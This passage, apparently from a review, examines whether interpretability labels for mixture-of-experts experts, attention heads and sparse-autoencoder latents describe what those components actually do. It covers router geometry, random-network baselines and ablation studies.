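Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including GitHub, ArXiv and medical papers, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert and source, they calculated the lift, which is how often the expert was used for that source relative to how often it was used overall. Most values were close to 1, though a few experts were used much more for one source. If experts specialised by source, most values would be near zero and a few very high. The test rules out only broad specialisation by source, not specialisation by topic, because one source contains many topics and a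 topic can occur in several sources.

The labels that scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, against 0.30 for token lists, came from RouterInterp, a method that Lasy and colleagues based on this hypothesis. It describes each expert by up to 45 latents, and its advantage over other written labels is informative too:

| Source of the label, gpt-oss-20b | Precision | Recall | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent pairs of neighbouring tokens | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
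| Whole passages with high router scores | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| SAE latents (RouterInterp) | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

(The last row uses an SAE with 64 active latents per token; the 0.49 came from the version with 128.) Labels from token pairs tended to be too narrow and labels from passages too broad, as expected if an expert has several separate triggers. The descriptions also look unrelated to one another. For example, one expert in layer 12 responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and scientific notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. The label "the bruise expert" would be accurate for only a minority of its tokens.

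Some of the other evidence is weaker than it seems. A classifier that predicted routing in layer 20 had an F1 of 0.28 when given one latent per token and 0.79 when given 128. This shows that routing depends on many latents, but they could all belong to one domain that the SAE has split finely.

### Are expert neurons less polysemantic?

Herbst and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about experts, partly from an experiment on the neurons inside them. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons it takes to recognise a concept. For a concept such as "this token is a digit", the procedure is:

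1. Collect tokens with and without the concept and record the activation of every neuron in a layer or expert.
2. Select the k neurons whose average activation differs most between the two groups.
3. Train a simple classifier on those k activations alone, and test it on other tokens.

If the classifier does well with k = 1, a single neuron carries the concept, but if it needs k = 32, the concept is spread over many neurons.

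Herbst and colleagues applied this to 58 concepts in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones, which send every token through the same feed-forward network. With k = 1, probes on experts often scored almost as well as with larger k, while probes on dense layers did clearly worse. The gap narrowed as k increased. The experts' advantage was larger in models that select a smaller fraction of their experts, and OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

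The method of choosing probes favours the mixture-of-experts models, however. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported only the best layer of a dense model and the best expert anywhere in a mixture-of-experts model. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. For the two OLMo models, this comes to:

| | OLMo-7B, dense | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for each concept | 32 layers | 1,024 experts |
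| Neurons in all candidates | 352,256 | 1,048,576 |
| Test tokens per candidate | about 1,250 | about 156 on average |

More candidates and fewer test tokens both make a lucky result more likely. If every probe in both models were really 80% accurate, the best of 32 would score about 82% on average on 1,250 tokens, and the best of 1,024 would score about 90% on 156 tokens. Herbst and colleagues describe a single split into training and test tokens, so they apparently used the same test tokens to choose the best probe and to score it.

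Filtering by the router can also change the balance of positive and negative examples. The original dataset had equal numbers of each, but an expert that receives 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives has a sample that is 89% positive. Without rebalancing, a classifier that labels every example positive gets an F1 of 0.94 on that sample, regardless of k.

These biases could also contribute to the trend across models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of its 128 experts in each layer, has 6,144 experts in total. Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8, has 256 and scored lower. The models with the sparsest routing therefore tend to have the most candidates. A fairer test would choose the expert using one set of tokens and score it on another, and would divide the dense layers into random groups of neurons so that the numbers of candidates match.

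A perfect probing score at k = 1 would show that one neuron is enough to recognise a concept, but that neuron could still respond to other things. For the invented neuron that responds to A with strength 3 and to B with strength 1, a threshold of 2 separates A from everything else. A probe for A would therefore score 1.0, even though B supplies 87% of the neuron's activation.

Routing may still reduce polysemanticity, since each expert has fewer features to represent. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) offers some support from toy models with 100 features and ten experts. Experts that gave more features their own dimension were used less on arbitrary inputs, but generally much more when those features were present.

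### How far do the two findings conflict?

An expert can serve many unrelated features even if each of its neurons responds to only one. An OLMoE expert, for example, has 1,024 neurons, so it could serve 1,024 unrelated features this way. Lasy and colleagues also point out that an expert's weights can keep its features separate while the router selects it for many different reasons.

The disagreement is about whether a single label can describe a whole expert. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and their labels predicted their own test examples well. But they searched 2 million tokens of text and drew each expert's labelling and test examples from the 40 sequences with the strongest outputs. An OLMoE expert with an average load receives 250,000 of those tokens. The 40 strongest sequences can all show the same task even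 if the expert mostly does other things, as with the top 20 examples of A.

Both descriptions could also be right, because Lasy and colleagues predict when the router selects an expert, while Herbst and colleagues look at where the expert's output is largest. The router might select an expert for a dozen unrelated reasons, and the expert might produce a large output for only one of them. Adding up the length of an expert's output vector over all its tokens, separately for each micro-domain, would show whether one task dominates. For now, the evidence favours superposed specialisation as an account of routing, and a narrow task label is best read as a description of where an expert's output is largest.

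The answer may also depend on the stage of training. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* measured specialisation with SAE latents and found that it did not rise steadily as models trained and improved.

### Why sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem

SAE training aims at one latent per feature, but it doesn't reward the SAE for finding the features that the model uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the usual objective as

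loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The sparsity term rewards using few latents per token, which can produce two kinds of misleading latent.

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one. A small SAE might have a latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks instead. The label "comma latent" would then accurately describe when that latent is active. But the model itself may use only the general category, in which case the label would be narrow because of the SAE's size. *Tree SAE* (2026) says that splitting gets worse as SAEs get larger.

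In feature absorption, a general latent survives but has gaps. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a latent for female names alongside one for "Lily". Suppose the model represents "Lily" as the sum of two vectors, d_female + d_Lily. An SAE can rebuild this in two ways:

| | Active latents on "Lily" | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "female name" writes d_female, "Lily" writes d_Lily | d_female + d_Lily |
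| Absorption | "Lily" writes d_female + d_Lily | d_female + d_Lily |

Absorption gives the same reconstruction with one fewer latent, so training favours it. The general latent then responds to every female name except "Lily". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as the case where a parent concept contains a child concept and the parent's latent is inactive on some part of the child.

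Absorption makes both labels wrong about causal role in ways that top examples wouldn't reveal. Removing the "female name" latent would leave "Lily" unaffected, which might suggest that the model doesn't use gender there. But removing the "Lily" latent would also remove the information that the name is female, which its label doesn't mention.

Researchers are trying to reduce these effects. *C²R* (2026), for instance, adds a training penalty when several latents share the activation of a single feature. But recovering a feature's direction well doesn't guarantee a useful latent. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 toy experiment by Bal in which an SAE had closely matched the directions of 22 known features. In a well-trained SAE, the latents for two of these features never activated when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, the same was true for up to 17 of the features.

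An SAE can also use many latents for a direction that has no effect at most positions. In a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues, an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to the direction with the most variance at one site in a model. Replacing the model's values along that direction with values from other inputs had no functional effect after the first position. An SAE that they trained end to end used only two latents for the same direction.

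## Does the label describe the component or the input it receives?

A token-type label can pass every check for frequency, position and superposition and still mainly describe the input text. The residual stream starts as the current token's embedding, so information about the token reaches every component in the early layers and many in the later ones. Almost any function of the stream will therefore take different values on different tokens, and researchers can sort a component's activity by token even if training never gave it a role that involves tokens.

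Even an untrained neuron with random input weights can look like a precise token detector. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the neuron's inputs on their embeddings follow a normal distribution. If the neuron is active only when its input is at least 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, about 12 tokens activate it, and they do so every time they occur. With embeddings from a trained model, those tokens might even have related meanings, because such models tend to give related tokens similar embeddings.

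### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how good labels look when there is no learning to describe. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
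|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Fully randomised | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | random, in the same way |
| Randomised except embeddings | random, in the same way | trained |
| Control | trained | a new random vector every time a token occurs |

A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether marked tokens fitted each label in the fuzzing test. Heap and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an active example gets a higher score than an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the control was close to guessing. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well.

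The control helps to explain the result. It has all the trained weights but no stable vector for any token, and its labels fail. The random networks have stable vectors but no training, and their labels succeed. So a high score in this experiment requires a consistent vector for each token but not a trained network. (The control can't show that the trained weights contribute nothing, because it gives them inputs unlike any they received in training.)

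One latent in layer 20 of a fully randomised network was most active on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The latent was responding to that one token, but its label described what sounds like an abstract concept, nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Random layers preserve this information because a weight matrix only changes the directions that carry it. If an input is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, the same sparse sum with new directions. An SAE may be able to recover z from either x or Wx. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network could also make its input look sparser. They do not establish whether this effect or preservation matters more in transformers.

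Another measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. This was the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens, calculated on the passages that activated it most. Entropy rose with depth in trained networks, so later latents were active on a wider range of tokens. It tended to stay lower in random networks, where most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. High entropy alone isn't evidence of learning, since the control had high entropy in every layer. But only the trained networks had latents with both high entropy and a good label score, meaning that one description fitted activity on many different tokens. Untrained networks also produce single-token latents, so a label such as "comma latent" is poor evidence of a learned feature.

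### Small models and chess

Other comparisons found a clearer difference. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap's group found a similar gap in their own smallest model, whose random versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The size of the SAEs may be part of the reason. Each had 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAEs had enough latents for one per token. Heap and colleagues likewise suggest that latents in larger SAEs are more specific and therefore easier to classify.

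They also discuss a 2024 study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Their explanation is that words are already sparse and meaningful. For example, "serendipitous" is rare and means much the same thing wherever it occurs. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or correspond to any one symbol in the input. A network that merely preserves its input will therefore look interpretable when the input is text but not when it is a chess game.

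Heap and colleagues tested one model family, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing learned in trained networks. They compared average scores, which can't establish whether a particular latent reflects learning.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. They built three baselines, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first froze the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, at random directions. The second did the same to the decoder, which determines what each latent writes. The third, soft-frozen baseline let each decoder vector move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

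The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones. With one common SAE design, labels predicted activity with an accuracy of 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAEs and 0.90 for the trained ones. The two also matched on causal editing, a test in which researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model places the city in Japan but still gives French as its language.

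The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 0.6 of the vector's length free to point in a learned direction (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction shows substantial learning. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse on several tests. In one comparison, the fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, the soft-frozen one 79%, and the two frozen ones about 60%. On causal editing, the frozen versions scored around 0.6 and the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74.

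For labels based on activity, the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline, because it fixes at random what each latent responds to. About 30% of its latents had label accuracies above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. So only a minority of random directions in a trained model get a good label, but that is enough to provide many convincing examples. The best single latent for recognising a concept such as sentiment reached an average accuracy of 0.65 with the frozen encoder and 0.70 with full training. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

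### Why routers send similar tokens to the same experts

For experts, there is a mathematical reason why a selection record may mainly describe the input. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router is a single matrix P. It multiplies the hidden state h, which is the normalised residual stream at a token, to give one score per expert. The scores of two tokens can therefore differ only as much as P can stretch the difference between their hidden states:

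‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P stretches any vector. If ‖P‖ is 2 and two hidden states are 0.1 apart, their scores are at most 0.2 apart. The paper proves a tighter bound. It uses only how much the router stretches vectors along the directions in which real hidden states vary most, and adds a usually small remainder for the other directions.

Wang and colleagues checked this on all pairs of tokens within 16 web texts, using the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but so did some pairs with different hidden states. Similar hidden states are therefore sufficient for similar scores but not necessary, although the paper's abstract says they are both.

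The bound also applies only to the scores, not the final selection. If the eighth and ninth experts have scores of 1.01 and 1.00, a tiny change can swap them. In one test, Wang and colleagues removed the minor directions of variation from the hidden states, keeping 1,200 of 2,048. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

The inequality holds for any matrix, including a random one, so an untrained router would also send similar tokens to similar experts, and researchers could sort its experts by token. Neurons and SAE latents also start by multiplying the residual stream by fixed weights, so the same reasoning applies to them.

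### Does a geometric cause make specialisation less real?

Wang and colleagues conclude that specialisation is a property of how the model arranges its hidden states, not of the routing architecture. This understates the role of the router's weights, which determine which differences between hidden states affect routing. Two tokens can have hidden states that are far apart in a direction that doesn't affect routing and still go to the same experts.

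Wang and colleagues give an example in their analysis of the load-balancing penalty, which discourages uneven use of experts during training. Suppose every hidden state is a shared vector plus an individual part, h = μ + ξ. If μ adds 3 to the score of expert 1 and nothing to the others, the router will choose expert 1 for almost every token. The penalty pushes the router to give μ the same effect on every expert's score, so that only ξ affects the choice. Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified penalty and small scores. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a penalty, hidden states become more alike with depth, but the router suppresses the shared direction and its scores stay varied. Trinity-Mini-Base balances its experts without a penalty, and its router shows no such suppression. The two models were also trained with different optimisers, so the comparison can't isolate the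 effect of the penalty.

Training can also shape the hidden states to suit the routing. *Self-Routing* takes expert scores directly from designated coordinates of the hidden state. Tokens form clearer groups by expert when plotted by these coordinates than by others, and the paper concludes that the model learns to place routing information there. The plot is weak evidence for this, because the same coordinates determine which expert each token goes to, so some separation would appear even without learning.

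A selection pattern with a geometric cause is still a fact about the model, since every router has to use some property of its input and the pattern predicts which tokens reach an expert. But the geometric explanation undermines the inference from a distinctive set of tokens to a distinctive skill. If a hospital assigned patients to doctors by surname, each doctor's list would have an obvious pattern unrelated to what the doctor was good at. An expert is more likely than such a doctor to adapt to what it is assigned, because training adjusts its weights only on the tokens it receives. Determining whether and how it has adapted requires examining its output.

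The geometry also needn't follow human categories. Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by 60 models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. They compared the experts that handled 80% of the work on each solution. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared about 60% of these experts, roughly as many as solutions to different problems written by the same model. Repeated solutions to one problem written by one model shared far more. A "geometry problems" label could therefore reflect the sample's writing style as much as its subject.

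### The same token in different contexts

If routing depends only on the current token, changing the context should not affect it. *OpenMoE* came close to claiming this for its own model, which has 32 experts per layer. Tokens such as "ed" and "an" went mostly to a few fixed experts, although "ed" occurs in words as different as "preferred" and "led". The paper called this pattern context-independent specialisation and used it to explain why some experts appeared to specialise in subjects. Expert 21 received much of the maths and code, but the router also tended to send it "=" and newline tokens, which are common in both. The routing of "ed" and "an" hardly changed between saved versions of the model, which suggests that it was fixed early in training.

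The plots behind this claim combine all the contexts in which a token occurs. When a token goes mostly to a few experts, context can have only a limited effect, but the plots can't show whether the remaining variation depends on context. The paper found the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, possibly because Mixtral's developers started from a model without experts. Wang and colleagues attribute the original finding to insufficient training, though that wouldn't readily explain the pattern in DeepSeek-MoE.

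In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context shared most of its experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. A six-token sentence tested in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. In the small model that Ternovtsii and Bilak built, "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" shared only 14% of the selected experts at the first two routing steps and 33% at the third. These single examples show that context can change the routing, but not how much it usually does.

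In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3.5 model with 256 experts per layer write 851 versions of a sorting function, and compared the eight experts it selected at matching positions. They counted two versions as the same program if both compiled to identical machine instructions, which usually meant that only comments and blank lines differed. The table gives the number of experts selected both times, divided by the number selected at least once. Random selection would give about 0.016.

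| Layer | Same token, same program | Same token, different program | Different token, same program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The token matters most in the first layer, and context matters more later. In layer 14, keeping the token and changing the program preserved more of the selection than keeping the program and changing the token, so the figures don't support Hayashi and colleagues' description of the middle layers as dominated by context. Every program answered the same request, which made the contexts unusually similar, and more varied text might reduce the token's advantage.

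Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested word meaning in six models, including DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". In some pairs the word has the same sense, and in others it doesn't. With k of N experts selected each time and o of them in common, their score is

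(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

where k²/N is the overlap expected by chance. Zero means chance overlap and 1 means identical selections. All six models had significantly higher scores when the sense was the same, especially in the middle layers. But the differences were small, at most about 0.06. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts, a difference of 0.06 is less than half an expert.

Olson and colleagues asked the model to define the word and recorded the routing where the word appeared again in the reply, which may have made meaning more prominent than usual. Sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to share a topic, which could produce the same difference. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the sentence and changed the word, for example from "glorious" to "splendid" or "notable". Words with equivalent meanings shared more experts. This could occur without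 any sensitivity to context, because words with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings.

In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the routing behind identical output tokens. For the token that ends a reply, fewer than 5% of the most similar routing records came from a different maths problem. But they recorded the routing while the model was predicting that token, so the router's input was an earlier token, which could differ. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same input token takes different routes.

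A domain label raises a similar problem, because an expert that receives a lot of code may just be receiving the tokens that are common in code. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied this in the neurons inside experts. They ranked neurons by the size of each one's contribution, including the router's weight, and took the top 6.25% for each kind of text. In six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Most of this gap remained when they considered only token types that occur in every domain. Shared tokens did account for part of the similarity between domains, so vocabulary explains some, but not all, of the pattern that *OpenMoE* described.

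### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different Wang) reached a conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization* that seems to conflict with domain specialisation. They ran three mixture-of-experts models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. In each layer, they looked for experts that were among the most heavily weighted in more than 80% of the domains, and kept those with the best combination of high and stable rank. They call this group the standing committee. It had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. That maximum occurred in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the committee was four of the 64 experts. The sets of top experts for two domains overlapped by about 0.87 on average, on the measure used in the table above.

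However, by default the paper records routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, so this may amount to another test with a fixed token. The paper reports an average Gini coefficient of 0.896, close to what a single token would give. This measure of inequality is 0 if all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 if one expert receives all the weight. If OLMoE sent every prompt to the same eight of its 64 experts with equal weights, the coefficient would be 1 − 8/64 = 0.875.

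The committees also change with the text. The paper repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages, which it divided into four groups. Small committees appeared again, but in the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, only 8 of the 32 committee members on MMLU were also members on the web pages. This supports the claim that a few experts often receive much of the weight across a collection, but not that the same few form a general core.

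Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that committees reflect information shared by the hidden states, such as common syntax. This is compatible with their argument that load balancing makes routers ignore shared directions, because balancing acts on the mixed text of a training batch, and the final tokens of exam questions are a much narrower set. Those tokens can share a direction that varies across ordinary text, and balancing does not make the router ignore such a direction. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, even a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts while the model processed them, but their routing diverged once the model began to write its answer to the question.

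*The Illusion of Specialization* describes committee members as controlling reasoning and syntax, because the router repeatedly sends them words such as "which", "suppose" and "the". This description is a token-type label for a group of experts, and the only evidence for it is the routing record.

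## What happens when labelled components are removed?

If "the comma expert" accurately describes an expert's role, removing that expert should harm the model's predictions at commas more than removing another expert that is equally active there. Few experiments test a label this directly. Some measure only overall quality, which can hide worse predictions for one kind of token, and others compare the labelled component with one that was hardly active.

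### Attention heads that survived pruning

Attention heads were among the first components to have their labels tested in this way. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. An encoder reads the English sentence and a decoder writes the translation. The encoder had 48 heads, and the study used three kinds of label for them:

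- A positional head puts its largest attention weight on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was the previous or the next token.
- A syntactic head puts its largest weight on a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as the subject of a verb. It has to be at least 10% more accurate than a rule that always picks the most common relative position for that relation.
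- A rare-word head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

The positional rule in the second definition is there to avoid mistaking position for grammar. In the English–Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the positional rule. The best head for finding the adjective that modifies a noun scored 81%, but the rule scored 80%, so a syntactic label would have been unjustified. The rare-word head in the same model picked out the rarest token in 66% of sentences, excluding those with only very common tokens. Subtitle sentences average eight tokens, so a random choice would be right about one time in eight.

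To find out which heads mattered, Voita's group pruned the encoder. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. On the harder of two datasets, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations, by only 0.15. On subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered every labelled function, and Voita and colleagues report that the specialised heads were the last to be removed.

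The order in which heads were pruned is better evidence than the survival of every function. A function shared by several heads would often survive by chance, because 17 heads chosen at random would include at least one of any three given heads 74% of the time. The researchers also looked for patterns mainly in heads that another method had already ranked as important, so the labelled heads were already more likely to survive pruning. And the encoder kept training as it lost heads, so functions could move between heads, and some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the kinds of attention that an encoder retains as it loses heads, but it is weaker evidence of what a particular head did in the original model.

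In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) also removed heads without retraining. They examined 64 heads in a model that summarises news articles. One appeared to focus on locations, and put about 30% of its attention on named entities, which made up 10% of the text. Switching off any single head made no significant difference to ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, except for one head that the model's training explicitly uses for copying words from the article.

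This is weak evidence against the location label, because the reference summaries average 56 tokens and a head that affected only place names would barely change the overlap. Counting the correct place names in the summaries with and without the head would have tested the label directly.

Pruning with retraining gave clearer results. The model lost 34 of its 64 heads, but its ROUGE-1 score fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. The location head was among those pruned, while all the positional heads stayed and made up almost half of the heads that remained. When Baan and colleagues then switched off single heads in the pruned model, six had a significant effect, and most of these were positional. Both studies therefore supported the positional label, although the effect of individual heads became visible only after pruning.

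In another version of the summariser, Baan and colleagues let heads set attention weights to exactly zero. They could remove 43 heads from this model. One of the ten remaining encoder heads attended almost only to the word "the", which they considered irrelevant to summarising. This head was not expendable, although the head with the more sensible label was. It therefore seems to have done something useful, but its label doesn't help to identify what. The encoder's vector at "the" can contain information from neighbouring words, so the head may have been collecting information about the nouns that follow. Or "the" may have been a harmless place to put attention when the head had nothing to contribute.

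### Do usage statistics predict which experts matter?

Engineers who shrink mixture-of-experts models often delete the experts with the lowest usage statistics, assuming that those experts matter least. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this assumption on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They used four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, its average routing weight when selected, and the average size and variability of its activations. They tested each statistic on five layers per model, for a total of 60 comparisons.

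For each comparison, they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position they ranked the experts that the router had selected, removed the highest-ranked one, and recorded the rise in loss. They then restored it and did the same for the lowest-ranked one:

D = rise in loss without the highest-ranked expert − rise in loss without the lowest-ranked expert
d = mean(D) / standard deviation(D)

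If the statistic tracks importance, D should be positive on average. Both experts were active on the same token, which makes the comparison fair in an important respect. None of the 60 results was significant under the study's criteria, which required a t-test and a Wilcoxon test to agree. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so extreme values affect it less. Every d was below 0.23.

The 95% intervals extend about 0.14 on either side of each estimate, so small effects remain possible. Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, but 44 of the 60 estimates are positive. For the size of an expert's activations, 14 of 15 estimates are positive, with an average d of 0.06. The comparisons aren't independent, since the statistics rank the same experts, but the pattern looks more like a very weak relationship than none.

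To check the method, they repeated the procedure with the router's weight for each expert at that token. This produced one significant effect, in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, interval 0.09 to 0.37). If D were normally distributed, the expert with the higher weight would matter more at about 59% of positions. They take this as proof that the method can detect an effect and that the 60 null results are not due to a lack of data.

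However, the two kinds of result are closer than that suggests. One usage statistic in Qwen's last layer had a d of 0.222, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.36. Engmann and colleagues dismissed it as noise because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036, above their corrected threshold of 0.0025. The OLMoE effect had a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01 for its set of tests, so the same rule would have dismissed it too.

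They also removed OLMoE's experts cumulatively, starting with the one with the highest weight at each token. The table gives the average rise in loss over 500 positions when they did this in one layer at a time.

| Experts removed, of 8 selected | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
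| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

Removing seven of the eight experts in layer 9 left the correct token with 92% of its former probability on average. Doing the same in layer 15, the last layer, left it with 65%. The damage in layer 15 was very uneven, with a median rise in loss below 0.02 but a rise of more than 2.6 at the worst-affected 5% of positions. A rise that large cuts the correct token's probability to less than a thirteenth of what it was.

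The audit tested usage statistics, not token labels, since it never sorted the damage by type of token. Its results are still partly relevant to labels, because "the router sends this expert 25% of all commas" is also a usage statistic, restricted to one kind of token, and selection frequency was a poor guide to importance in all three models. But an expert that receives many commas could still matter more at commas than elsewhere, and averages over all tokens would not show it. The few positions with severe damage in layer 15 would be a good place to look for such a pattern. In OLMoE's earlier layers, removing almost any single expert does little harm on average, so a small average effect there is weak evidence against a label.

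### Labels that predict an expert's output

Herbst and colleagues tested their machine-written expert labels with new sentences. A language model read each label and wrote sentences containing a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They ran 20 such sentences for each of 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts and measured the expert's direct contribution to the target's logit:

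contribution = (normalised expert output) · (unembedding vector of the target)

In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the eight largest. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it in 80% of cases.

A strength of the test is that each label had to predict both a trigger and a target in text selected without using the expert. But the top-eight criterion is easy to meet. OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts and the rest contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is automatically in the top eight. Ranking first is harder. The 80% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an expert with an average load is not selected on 87.5% of tokens.

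Nothing was removed in this experiment, so it is attribution, not intervention. It shows that the expert's output pointed towards the target word, but not that the model would have predicted the word less strongly without that output. Herbst and colleagues call the result causal, although they also recommend ablations for validating labels.

Ternovtsii and Bilak intervened on labelled experts in their small model, where each expert is a single neuron. The model's router places tokens and experts in one 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's (cosine routing). They named each expert after the words its output vector promotes rather than the tokens it receives. For each of four categories, they blocked one labelled expert and measured the total probability of words in that category, on prompts suited to the category.

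| Category | Change after blocking the labelled expert | Change after blocking a random expert |
|---|---|---|
| Words about time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Connectives such as "moreover" | −0.4% | 0.0% |

Two labels passed this test and two failed. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the failures to the router rarely selecting those two experts on the test prompts. In that case, those two labels describe what the experts would write if the model used them.

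The same explanation weakens the control. The router selects about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts for each token, so a random expert is almost never active, and blocking it usually changes nothing. Blocking a different expert that the router had selected would show whether the effect on time words is specific to the labelled expert.

Their other interventions add some support. Replacing the output vector of the expert for places lowered the probability of place names by 45.8% on suitable prompts and had no effect on unrelated ones. Steering the router's input towards the expert for time words raised the probability of those words on 43 of 44 prompts, by a median of 321%. The same kind of steering raised the probability of number words by 63% on suitable prompts, even though blocking the number expert had no effect. So making a kind of word more likely by steering towards an expert doesn't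 show that the model ordinarily depends on that expert. The models have fewer than 100 million parameters, and Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that the results extend to large ones.

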